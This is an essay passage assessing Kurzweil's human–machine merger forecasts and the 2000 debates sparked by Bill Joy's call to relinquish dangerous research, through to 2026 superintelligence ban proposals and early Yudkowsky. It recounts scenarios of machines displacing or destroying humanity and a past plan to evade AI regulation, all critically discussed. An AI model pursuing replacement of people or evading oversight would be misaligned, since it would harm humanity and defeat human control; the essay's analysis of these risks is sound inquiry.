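In a 2024 interview reported by PC Gamer, Kurzweil said of people who don't want the merger that "they thought they didn't want phones either". He also used phones to address concerns about cost, arguing that they were once expensive and bad but are now cheap and good, and that about three quarters of the world's people have one, so "this issue goes away over time".

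The phone illustrates falling prices well, but someone who buys a phone late loses little and catches up on the day of purchase. By Kurzweil's own figures, waiting for the merger would put people at a much greater disadvantage. If the artificial part of the mind grows from thousands to millions of times the brain's capacity in about ten years, it doubles every year. Someone whose equipment is five years out of date would have 1/32 of the capacity of someone with the latest version. Meanwhile, the early buyers would be competing for jobs, property and political power against people who couldn't follow what they were doing.

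Refusing to merge may not be much of a choice either. An older profile in Fortune reports his view that by 2045 "strictly biological" humans won't be able to keep up. In the 2001 essay he was reassuring about them, writing that the superhuman intelligences would seem to be their "transcendent servants" and that looking after them would take only a trivial part of the machines' ability. This means kindness would take the machines little effort, but it doesn't give them a reason to be kind. It also leaves people who don't merge in roughly the position of Moravec's pensioners, without the vote that Moravec thought would protect them.

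People who lose their jobs before the merger face a more immediate problem. According to the Cato Institute's review, Kurzweil cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that existing technology could automate 63% of working time in developed economies. He thinks half of that change could happen by 2030, although McKinsey expected it to take until 2045. He expects the welfare state to support those who lose work. In a passage quoted in Hawkins's *The many and the singularity*, he argues that AI will make medicine, food and housing so cheap during the 2030s that today's share of national income will pay for "a very comfortable standard of living".

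This may work for medicine, but it is much less convincing for housing, because robots can't make more land, the same problem that threatened Moravec's pension. Sam Kean makes a similar point about food in The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg*, writing that "there's no Moore's Law for tomatoes". The dates don't fit well either. If Doreen loses her job in 2030, she has to wait until some time in the following decade for the cheap necessities and until 2045 for the merger.

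Kurzweil admits that benefits won't replace the sense of purpose people get from work. But The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* found him too relaxed about the transition. Kurzweil calls the growth of inequality over half a century "misleading" because it leaves out the value people get from social media, and he praises gig work for its flexibility. Rich (2024), in a review reprinted in *New Book*, quoted his promise that life will improve "if we can meet the scientific, ethical, social and political challenges" and observed that this condition covers nearly everything that matters.

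The remaining worry is who controls the equipment. Kurzweil raised it himself in 2001, in an essay that was partly a reply to Bill Joy's call to give up dangerous research. He warned that governments or extremists could put nanobots in the water supply to influence people's thoughts. He took some comfort from the way people had dealt with computer viruses, but no one can wipe a brain and start again, as they can with an infected laptop. The Cato Institute's reviewer, who shares Kurzweil's dislike of regulation, still thought Kurzweil underestimated what governments might do with the technology.

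Even honest suppliers can fail. Second Sight, an American company, sold a retinal implant that gave some blind people crude vision. It stopped making the device in 2019 and nearly went bankrupt the following year, leaving more than 350 people with hardware in their eyes that nobody would repair or upgrade. A person who had merged with a machine would have the same problem with part of their mind if its supplier failed.

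### Searle's chess room

In April 1999 the philosopher John Searle reviewed *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books, under the title *I Married a Computer*. He asked readers to imagine a man who can't play chess, locked in a room with a rule book. Someone passes him symbols that mean nothing to him, and he uses the book to look up which symbols to pass back. The symbols he receives stand for chess positions and his replies are winning moves, but he has no idea that he is playing chess. Searle argued that Deep Blue also had no idea that it was playing chess, and that making such a machine faster gives no reason to think it is conscious.

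This revives Penrose's worry about fading awareness, since more and more of a merged Doreen's thinking would happen in computers.

Kurzweil replied in the magazine's letters pages, and he later spent ten pages of *The Singularity Is Near* on Searle's argument. His best answer is that the man is only one part of a system that understands, just as a neuron is only one part of a person who understands English. Searle had long since replied that if the man memorised the rule book and did everything in his head, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand the symbols. Kurzweil's side can say that a second mind would then be running in the man's head without his knowledge, which sounds absurd but is hard to disprove.

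Neither man could win this argument with evidence, as Kurzweil more or less concedes in his 2001 essay when he accepts that no objective test can prove that something is conscious. He predicts that people will believe the machines anyway, because they will be extremely persuasive, and he calls this "a political prediction, not a philosophical argument". That is candid, but it won't help Doreen decide whether to have the procedure. Chalmers's argument about gradually replaced neurons gives her a better reason for hope than anything in Kurzweil's reply.

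### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed Kurzweil's dates instead. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published by MIT Technology Review in October 2011, they argued that fast hardware is useless without software to match, and that writing this software would require a deep scientific understanding of how people think. They argued that such understanding doesn't double at regular intervals, because as researchers learn more about a natural system, they find more complications and need more specialised knowledge to make further progress. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake.

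Kurzweil answered in the same magazine that the brain can't be endlessly complicated, because its design has to fit in the genome. In 2001 he had estimated that design at about 100 million bytes with the repetition removed, roughly the size of Microsoft Word at the time. The number is a fair estimate of how much information the genome carries, but turning that information into a brain also takes a living cell and the laws of chemistry, so the genome alone doesn't contain everything needed to understand how the brain works.

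Developments in AI have supported Kurzweil. Developers avoided the brake by training large neural networks on enormous amounts of text, without first finding out how people think. Kurzweil had favoured a somewhat different route, since he thought copying the brain was the most promising way to get the software. But he had also written in 2001 that computers would learn to read during the 2010s and could then work through all the world's literature, which closely matches what happened.

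Allen and Greaves still have a very strong case against the merger, though. A company can build an intelligent machine without understanding the brain, but it can't connect the machine to the parts of the brain that handle abstract thought unless it knows what signals to send them. Kean doubted that such different systems could work together and wondered whether the result would be "an incoherent jumble". That is probably too pessimistic, because people with cochlear implants learn over some months to hear speech from very strange signals. But the implants use the nerve that normally carries sound to the brain, and the brain has no such nerve for receiving fully formed ideas.

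### Dreyfus and the monkey in the tree

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, objected to treating every success as a step towards the final goal. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he quoted his brother Stuart, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the Moon. The monkey does get higher, and a graph of its height would show progress, even though climbing trees can't get it to the Moon.

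Kurzweil replies in his 2024 book with a story about Tomaso Poggio, an AI expert at MIT. In October 2014 Poggio said that getting a machine to describe the contents of a picture would need another cycle of basic research, and he estimated it was at least two decades away. The following month, Google presented a program that could do it. Kurzweil argues that people call a task uniquely human until a machine does it, and then decide that it was never very important.

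The story shows that experts can be too pessimistic, but they can also be too optimistic. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five cases, including Dreyfus and Kurzweil, and found that experts were generally overconfident. Dreyfus's objection has weakened mainly because a single AI system can now write, program, translate and prove theorems, so researchers are no longer extrapolating from a few narrow tricks. The objection still applies to the merger, which would have to be extrapolated from early successes such as a paralysed person moving a cursor by thought.

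### 2029, seen from December 2026

The 1999 version of the forecast already looks close to right. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported that judges in five-minute typed conversations took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor requires a much harder test, with two-hour interviews. Still, when Kurzweil chose 2029, many observers thought that no machine would ever pass, and his 2024 book cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts put human-level AI around 2060.

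Some forecasters now think Kurzweil's date of 2029 is too late. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. Every forecaster in the update thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Previously, even the forecaster with the earliest date gave the first milestone only even odds of arriving before 2029. The main evidence for the revision is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, so another estimate could push the dates later again.

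In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The best model also still falls short on most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. These are tasks people do at a computer, whereas Kurzweil's 2024 version of the forecast covers every human skill, including laying bricks and calming a frightened patient. AI could plausibly surpass people at most intellectual work by 2029, but the full forecast will probably fail on physical skills unless robots improve much faster than they have so far.

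Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast released on 6 December 2026 that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity". Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that Altman expects nanobots too, but wants governments to limit how far AI's intelligence may exceed people's, so that people can still understand and control what happens. Kurzweil would instead close the gap by making people more intelligent, which requires an interface that nobody has built.

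### What brain implants can do

Surgeons have given more than a million people cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve through about twenty electrodes each. Newer implants mostly read signals from the brain. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, makes one with 1,024 electrodes that lets paralysed people control a computer. The company said in September 2025 that twelve people had received it. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, described an implant for a man who had almost lost his speech to motor neurone disease. It turned his attempts to talk into words with about 97% accuracy, at around 32 words a minute.

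For him this is wonderful, but Doreen can already talk about five times as fast, so it would slow her down. The same is true of nearly every current implant, because it restores only part of an ability that healthy people have. None makes anyone smarter, and nobody has put working nanobots into a human brain.

Kurzweil would say that the early part of an exponential curve always looks like this, so the rate of growth matters. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. Neuralink's device has one electrode for every 84 million neurons in the brain. Going from a thousand electrodes to a million would require ten doublings, or 70 years at the historical rate. To reach a million by 2045, the number would have to double about every two years, and it would still be far smaller than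 the billions of nanobots in Kurzweil's plan. A useful connection may not need that many, but it would also have to write complicated information into the brain, which is harder than reading it.

AI could speed this up. If machines surpass human researchers by 2029, they might design in a few years what would otherwise take a century, and Kurzweil's schedule more or less requires that pace. But people would then spend up to 16 years alongside machines cleverer than themselves before they could merge with them. During that time, people would rely on those machines, or on the companies that own them, to raise everyone else to the machines' level.

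They would also have to live until 2045, when Doreen will be 71 and Kurzweil 97. *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (Gefen, 2026) describes Kurzweil's latest forecast, that by 2032 medicine will reach "longevity escape velocity" and add at least a year of healthy life for every year that passes. Scientists were intrigued but far from convinced. In the longest-lived countries, life expectancy rose by about three months a year for most of the past two centuries, but the rise has since slowed, so the rate would have to more than quadruple within six years. Researchers would then have to follow patients for many more years to find out whether it had happened.

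## Bill Joy's call to give up dangerous research, and the debate of 2000

Bill Joy was Kurzweil's most famous critic in 2000, though he believed most of Kurzweil's forecasts. He was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large American computer maker. As a student at Berkeley, he had developed a version of the Unix operating system that helped to spread the internet. In an April 2000 essay for Wired, Joy argued for what he called relinquishment, meaning that scientists should stop doing some research because it was so dangerous.

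### From a hotel bar to Wired

Joy dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he and Kurzweil both spoke at a technology conference. Joy was sitting in the hotel bar with Searle when Kurzweil came over, and Kurzweil and Searle resumed an argument from an earlier panel. Kurzweil said that people would become robots or fuse with them. Searle said this couldn't happen, because robots couldn't be conscious.

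Kurzweil's claims worried Joy, and Searle's did not reassure him. His worry was reasonable, because a robot can take people's jobs or land without feeling anything. Kurzweil gave him part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and Joy thought it understated the dangers. He then read Moravec's *Robot*, in which robots displace people as northern mammals displaced southern marsupials. He flew to Los Angeles to consult the computer designer Danny Hillis, whose knowledge of the subject he respected more than anyone's. Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Moravec had told Platt much the same, but people can get used to changes that harm them.

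Joy's own work also alarmed him. He had expected computer chips to stop improving around 2010, but in 1999 a physicist told him that circuits built from single molecules were now practical, and he came to expect computers a million times as powerful by 2030. He had also spent decades trying to make software reliable, with limited success. He concluded that engineers overestimate their ability to design things, and he saw little reason to trust anyone's plan for a superintelligent robot.

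### Kaczynski's two futures

The passage in Kurzweil's book that troubled Joy most starts by supposing that machines can do everything better than people. Readers learn only on the next page that the passage was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. One bomb gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy called Kaczynski criminally insane but thought, correctly, that this didn't refute his argument.

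Kaczynski described two outcomes. In one, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions work better. Eventually society becomes too complicated for people to run, and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". Nobody plans this, and the machines don't seize power.

In Kaczynski's other outcome, people keep control of the machines, but only a tiny elite holds that control, and it no longer needs anyone else's work. If the elite is ruthless, it may exterminate everyone else. If it is humane, it may use propaganda to lower the birth rate until the rest of humanity dies out. If it is soft-hearted, it looks after them. Doreen would have a home, enough to eat and a wholesome hobby, and she would receive "treatment" if she complained. Kaczynski thought such people might be happy but would have the status of domestic animals, which is also how Butler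 and Bernal described their contented humans.

Both outcomes are plausible, but Kaczynski left out a future in which millions of people share control through elections, courts and ownership. Moravec's pension depended on that future. Kulveit and colleagues have since given detailed reasons to doubt that voters could keep their power, whereas Kaczynski merely asserted that a small elite already controls all large systems.

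The passage is also hard to reconcile with Joy's solution. Kaczynski feared that a few people would have too much power, while Joy mostly feared that too many people would have the power to destroy. Stopping millions of people from making weapons would require inspectors with access to every laboratory, and whoever commanded those inspectors would be very powerful.

### Why Joy thought control would fail

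Joy worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, which means building machines from individual molecules. All three could produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a replicator that copied itself every hour would number nearly 17 million after a day, given enough energy and raw material. In the worst case, described by the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler, tiny artificial organisms would spread like pollen and reduce all life on Earth to dust within days.

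Nuclear weapons require rare materials and a large organisation. Joy expected the newer technologies to require only knowledge, which would allow a small group to kill on the same scale. Simple arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose 1,000 people know how to make a deadly germ, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of releasing it in any year. The chance that somebody does is about 0.1% a year. If a million people know how, it is

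1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

Joy considered two defences and rejected both. The first was Drexler's proposal for an artificial immune system that would hunt down dangerous replicators, but Joy thought it might attack harmless life, as real immune systems sometimes do. The second, escaping into space, would leave most people behind. He concluded that the only realistic choice was "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Under his proposal, governments would inspect companies as well as military laboratories, and scientists would take something like a doctor's oath and report colleagues who broke it.

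Joy knew that stopping would be hard. The physicists who built the atomic bomb started because they feared Hitler would get one first, but they continued after Germany surrendered. Joy blamed the project's momentum, and he expected commercial competition to create strong momentum behind the research he wanted to stop.

Joy took hope from the example of biological weapons. The United States gave them up on its own in 1969, and most other countries later joined it in the treaty of 1972. But the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, and the treaty has never had inspectors. The chemical weapons treaty of 1993, which does have inspectors, has worked much better, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. However, both treaties ban weapons rather than knowledge, and biologists still study anthrax,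 so neither is a precedent for the broader ban Joy wanted.

Events since 2000 have supported Joy most on disease. In 2002 researchers in New York State announced that they had made a working poliovirus from its published genetic sequence and mail-order DNA. But no small group has yet caused mass destruction with an engineered germ, partly because knowledge isn't enough. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but when it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, it used a harmless strain. Joy's fears about nanotechnology have held up worst. He thought a machine that could assemble almost anything from molecules was quite likely by 2020, and nobody has built one.

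### Kurzweil's narrower ban

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, accepted the dangers and claimed some credit for alerting Joy to them. He objected to giving up whole fields because cancer patients would lose treatments and countries that stopped would fall behind economically. Research would also continue underground, he argued, leaving terrorists with a monopoly on deadly expertise. He quoted Kaczynski, who had written that nobody can remove the bad parts of technology and keep the good ones, because modern medicine depends on physics, chemistry, computing and a rich economy.

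Yet Kurzweil did support giving up some dangerous technology, which he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. Nanotechnologists would agree never to build anything that could replicate in the natural environment. Under a design called the broadcast architecture, their machines would have to get the instructions for copying themselves from a secure central computer, so a machine that escaped couldn't multiply.

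This proposal is much better than banning nanotechnology because it gives up one dangerous design and keeps the rest of the field, although an attacker who broke into the central computer could send out harmful instructions. But Kurzweil admitted that it can't work for natural organisms, where Joy's case was strongest, because every living cell already carries its own instructions.

Kurzweil relied on regulators, police surveillance and new defences to protect people from disease. He estimated that the harm from computer viruses was less than a thousandth of the benefit from computers, and expected a far more vigorous response to anything lethal. Covid-19 has since tested this idea. Moderna designed a vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but testing and manufacturing took most of the year, and well over a million people had died by the time regulators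 in Europe and America authorised the first vaccines. Someone who wanted to cause a pandemic could also release several germs at once. Kurzweil showed that Joy's ban was too broad, but he did not refute Joy's reason for proposing it.

### Max More's case against stopping

Max More, a philosopher and transhumanist, was much angrier. In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling", and accused Joy of not having done his reading. More also got the essay's origin wrong, naming Moravec instead of Searle in the conversation Joy heard.

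He argued that it was unworkable because six billion people would never agree to it. The world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are frightening and fairly easy to detect. If only responsible countries gave up the new technologies, they would leave themselves defenceless against everyone else.

The nuclear record is better than More suggested. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but nine have it today. Treaties, inspections and pressure from allies greatly slowed the spread, though they didn't stop it. More's argument was stronger when he said that germs and software are harder to monitor than uranium.

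His ethical argument was about the people whom new technology could save. He described ageing and death as a "serial extinction" of humanity, one person at a time, and he thought Joy had ignored its victims. He also compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which the tiniest chance of eternal damnation outweighs every ordinary cost. The comparison is unfair, because Joy was talking about a large risk. He cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction was at least 30%, and Kurzweil's view that humanity had only "a better than even chance of making it through".

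Whether a ban is worth its cost depends heavily on whether it would work. Suppose the risk of extinction really was 30%, and a ban had just a 1% chance of removing it. For a population of six billion, that would save

0.01 × 0.30 × 6 billion = 18 million lives on average,

even without counting future generations. A ban that held up a treatment able to save a million people a year would have to last 18 years to cost as much. But if a badly enforced ban raised the risk from 30% to 31%, as More feared it might, it would cost 60 million lives on average. So More's best argument against Joy was that a partial ban could backfire, which neither man had much evidence about.

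More added that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it might still be wrong, because he found mere survival "ethically and spiritually inadequate". He was entitled to gamble his own life on that view, but Doreen, who might be quite content with survival, would have to take the same gamble.

### What the forecasts left out

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid of the University of California, Berkeley, thought Joy and Kurzweil had made the same mistake. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), they argued that both men predicted a technology's consequences from the technology alone and ignored how society shapes them. For example, genetically modified food had looked unstoppable until protesters and worried shoppers forced companies to change course.

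This is a good answer to anyone who calls the future inevitable, including Moravec. It is a weaker objection to Joy, who was trying to start this kind of public resistance. The argument works best for technologies that reach people through shops and workplaces, where customers can refuse them and governments can regulate them. If one person releases a germ, society has no such chance to adjust.

Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted that society could make these choices wisely. The Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* quotes his objection that we can't even say whether cars have been good on balance, so we have no hope of judging technologies before they exist. He was right that nobody can predict everything a technology will do, but people could have banned or changed cars after discovering their problems. Nobody can reverse an extinction, so if a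 technology might cause one, our inability to predict the outcome is a reason for more caution.

### Will spiritual robots replace humanity?

Joy, Kurzweil and Moravec met on 1 April 2000 at "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?", a public symposium at Stanford University. Its organiser was Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University best known for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, his 1979 book about minds, machines and self-reference. The announcement, *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, forwarded by the computer pioneer Doug Engelbart (2000), called Kurzweil's and Moravec's scenarios surrealistic but said their books were not the work of crackpots. It asked whether today's children or grandchildren would be the last generation to experience "the human condition".

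According to the Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), an attendee's account, 700 to 800 people came to the event. Eight speakers took part, with Hofstadter as moderator.

| Speaker | Known for | What they expected for people |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | Forecasting a merger with machines | Richer lives, with much of their experience virtual |
| Bill Joy | Sun Microsystems | A serious risk of extinction |
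| Hans Moravec | Robotics | Change into something nobody can foresee, with more possibilities than before |
| John Holland | Inventing genetic algorithms, which improve solutions by mutation and selection | No equally intelligent machines by 2100 |
| Ralph Merkle | Nanotechnology | Home machines that could make whatever people needed |
| Kevin Kelly | Editing Wired | Freedom from unwanted work, and no replacement |
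| Frank Drake | The search for intelligent life in space | Little on this question, as he talked mainly about radio telescopes |
| John Koza | Inventing genetic programming, which evolves computer programs | Intelligent machines only after a huge increase in computing power |

One dispute was about timing. Holland said that software had improved far more slowly than hardware, and that 30-year forecasts always fail unless a strong theory supports them. *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, by the Slashdot user csy, reports Holland's example of the board game Go, where adding rows to the board multiplies the possible positions so quickly that faster computers can't keep up. Kurzweil claimed that software was improving exponentially too, but when Holland pressed him, he mentioned only better programming tools.

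Kurzweil gave a poor answer, but he has turned out to be closer to the truth. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by learning which moves were worth considering instead of searching through them all. Later systems learned to write and reason even though researchers still have no strong theory of intelligence.

The sharper dispute was about relinquishment. In *Re*, another attendee's account, Linksvayer (2000) recalled that Joy put the risk of human extinction at 30–50% and suggested making companies strictly liable for any harm their technologies caused. Koza supported Joy, while Merkle and Moravec opposed him with some help from Kurzweil.

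In a transcript on organism.earth, Moravec compares Joy's worry to Alfred Nobel's about dynamite. He says anyone can learn to make explosives and a few people use them to kill, but society has developed ways to cope. He puts the chance of stopping the new technologies at "essentially zero", because even a slight improvement lets one company grow at another's expense. If somebody made a new disease, he argues, it might do considerable damage, but a thousand times as many people would work on defeating it. He adds that people could escape disease altogether by moving their minds into machines.

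Moravec's thousand defenders are an advantage, but they start work after the disease has spread. Dynamite is also a poor comparison, because it can't reproduce itself. Uploading can't help someone who catches a fatal disease before anyone knows how to upload a mind.

Merkle said that nobody should ban nanotechnology before finding out whether it favoured attackers, as nuclear missiles do, or defenders, as castles did. Joy asked him which side biological weapons favoured, and Merkle said he wasn't sure. csy found this answer embarrassing, but a commenter on csy's summary disagreed, and recalled that Joy later asked the audience the same question about nanotechnology. About half thought it favoured attackers and a third thought it favoured defenders, but over two thirds raised their hands when Merkle asked whether they needed more research to find out.

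More research on biological weapons may cause harm, because someone may have to make an engineered germ to find out whether a vaccine can stop it. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory.

Kurzweil read a mock press release in which Joy announced that he was giving up all work on hardware and software, and the audience laughed. Half an hour later, Kurzweil conceded that racing ahead with everything was probably naive and that some caution would be wise.

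Kelly gave the most reassuring answer. In The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, he argued that replacement is rare in nature because new species usually find new niches instead of taking over existing ones. He attributed most extinctions to causes such as comets and climate change. He liked Moravec's idea of robots as children, but he wanted to train them to be good citizens before letting them go, and he saw no reason why they wouldn't value people.

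Kelly overlooked the species that humans have wiped out. Sailors didn't want the dodo's way of life, but they hunted it and brought animals that ate its eggs, and it was extinct within a century. A new species can destroy an old one without wanting its place. Kelly was right that robots could have good values, but seeing no reason for them to dislike people doesn't mean we should expect them to care about us.

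### Why nobody denied that machines could think

Hofstadter told the audience that he had stacked the panel by leaving out anyone who thought intelligence requires a biological brain. He wanted to discuss what would follow if machines could have minds, and a critic like Searle, whose argument with Kurzweil had first worried Joy, would have turned the discussion back to whether they could. Linksvayer pointed out that this hadn't excluded opponents of technology, since Joy was there to argue that some technology was too dangerous.

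The panel used its four and a half hours sensibly, and it was well placed to discuss whether robots would replace humanity, but not whether anything of value would remain if they did. Calling the robots "spiritual" in the title presupposed that they would have inner lives. If they didn't, nobody would be left to enjoy the future once they had replaced us, and Kelly's comparison of them with children would lose most of its appeal.

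That October, Kurzweil, Moravec and Joy answered similar questions at a conference at Carnegie Mellon University, Joy in a recording. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* (2000) reported that Raj Reddy, the founder of the university's Robotics Institute, expected none of their predictions to come true, because society wouldn't spend billions of dollars on robots that exceeded human abilities. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. Joy's view that competition and profit would drive the research was much more accurate.

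### Hofstadter changes his mind

When Hofstadter organised the symposium, he thought human-level AI was possible but probably hundreds of years away. A program by the composer David Cope had already shaken him. It imitated famous composers, and when Hofstadter tested it on an audience of music professors, many mistook its imitation of Chopin for genuine Chopin.

By 2023 Hofstadter had given up his old timetable. In an interview excerpted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* (2023), he said that AI might far surpass people within five years, or perhaps twenty, and that humanity would then have "handed the baton over to our successors". The symposium's announcement in 2000 had used the same image, in a question about whether people would soon pass on "the spiritual baton". The prospect terrified Hofstadter, and he said he thought about it every day. He could have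 accepted the change over centuries, but he saw it happening in a few years.

Hofstadter was especially surprised that language models worked at all. Signals travel in only one direction within each step of such a model, and he had believed that deep thought requires loops in which a mind represents itself. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, Aaronson (2026) thinks Hofstadter's theory has failed as a recipe for AI. Today's systems outperform most people at most well-defined intellectual tasks, and nobody had to build self-reference into them.

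Aaronson doesn't count the way a model takes each word it produces as input for the next one. That is a kind of loop, though much simpler than the ones Hofstadter had in mind. Hofstadter also wanted his loops to explain what makes a being an "I", and good performance on tasks doesn't tell us whether he was wrong about that.

Hofstadter admitted to feeling that people might be eclipsed "rightly so", because they forget things and contradict themselves. This seems far too harsh. A person with a bad memory doesn't deserve to be pushed aside by someone with a better one, and it is hard to see why a machine with a better memory should have a stronger claim. According to The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023), he still warned against treating language models as reliable authorities on a world they had never experienced.

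When asked for a historical comparison, he named fire. He thought people might already have set the forest on fire, and he saw no way to go back.

### Proposals to ban superintelligence

Others think there is still time to stop. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The statement has no legal force, but more than 100,000 people have signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

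The statement's proposed ban is much narrower than what Joy called for. It would not restrict nanotechnology, genetic engineering or most AI research, so a laboratory could still use AI to look for cancer drugs. That answers much of More's ethical objection. The ban would also end if the two conditions were met, whereas Joy never said what would make it safe to resume the research he wanted stopped.

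But a law against superintelligence has to specify when developers must stop, and they may not know how capable a system is until they have trained it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, is meant to address this by also outlawing systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January.

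*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, a November 2026 article in Reason, states the main objection in its title. Kurzweil raised the same difficulty in 2000 when he asked at what level people should relinquish technology. Banning only the finished superintelligence may be too late, but banning every step towards it would take away tools that people already use. Casar has since made a narrower ban, covering recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress. I. J. Good expected this process, in which AI builds better AI, to cause an intelligence explosion.

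In one respect, relinquishment looks more practical for AI than it did when Joy proposed it. He assumed that dangerous technologies would require knowledge but no rare materials or large facilities. But training the most capable AI models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors could find these far more easily than a pathogen grown in a basement. This advantage may not last, because better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, and anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it.

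An American law also wouldn't stop laboratories in China, so More's warning about disarming only the responsible still applies. Avoiding that outcome would take an agreement between governments, with inspections of chips and data centres on both sides. Neither the statement nor the bill would create such an agreement by itself.

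## The Singularity Institute's change from hope to alarm

In July 2000, three months after Joy asked scientists to stop, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute to build a superintelligence as quickly as possible. He was a 20-year-old American who had taught himself about AI without going to high school, and an entrepreneur named Brian Atkins funded the institute. By the end of 2002, Yudkowsky had concluded that his original design would have wiped out the human race. He still believed that a superintelligence was coming and that a good one could give people wonderful lives, but he no longer believed that it would be good by default.

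### "As fast as possible"

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky recalled reading in a library copy of a story by Vinge that the world would pass beyond our understanding, and deciding on the spot to devote his life to the idea. Within months, aged 17, he published an essay, "Staring into the Singularity". *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), the email announcing it, recommended it to "all humans on the planet Earth" and gave the essay's interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

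He had a humane reason to hurry. In a later version of the essay, he wrote that he had had enough of a planet where 150,000 people die every day. At that rate, if a superintelligence could end death, each year of delay would mean about 55 million more deaths.

Yudkowsky (1998) explained in *Singularity Analysis* why he was willing to trust such a machine. He thought that "questions of morality are questions of truth", and that a cleverer mind is better at finding truths. If programmers gave the machine arbitrary goals, it would see no good reason for them and drop them as it rewrote itself. He estimated an 85% chance that this would become certain at some level of intelligence.

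That didn't mean people would survive. If the machines needed atoms and didn't consider people valuable, Yudkowsky wrote, "we're dead", and he admitted that he had no idea what they would think. He accepted that the ultimate good might mean "rendering down all of humanity for spare atoms". Like Moravec, the young Yudkowsky would have had people give way, but to a moral truth that nobody had discovered yet rather than to their mechanical children.

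He also had an argument that building the machine had to be right, which he reconstructed with some embarrassment in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, on the website Read the Sequences. Let p be the probability that life has a meaning, and let V be the value of building a superintelligence in that case, since it would find out what the meaning was and act on it. If life has no meaning, nothing is worth anything. The average value of building the machine is then

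p × V + (1 − p) × 0 = pV

which is positive however small p is.

The zero is a mistake, because Doreen would rather not be killed whether or not life has a cosmic meaning. The second term should include a large loss, so the total could easily be negative. V may be wrong too, because a machine that found out what was right might not care.

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set a deadline of 2010 for reaching the Singularity, and preferably 2005, because Yudkowsky feared that a war fought with nanotechnology would destroy humanity first. He shared Joy's fear but drew the opposite conclusion. He hoped that Silicon Valley millionaires would fund the work. He wrote that supporters should oppose any attempt to regulate AI and evade any regulations that passed, if necessary by moving to Australia or China. He thought the safest path was for nobody outside "the technophilic minority" to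 take an interest, though he doubted that this would last. His plan was worse than Moravec's on the question of who decides, because Moravec's at least let people vote.

### A donor who wanted to live

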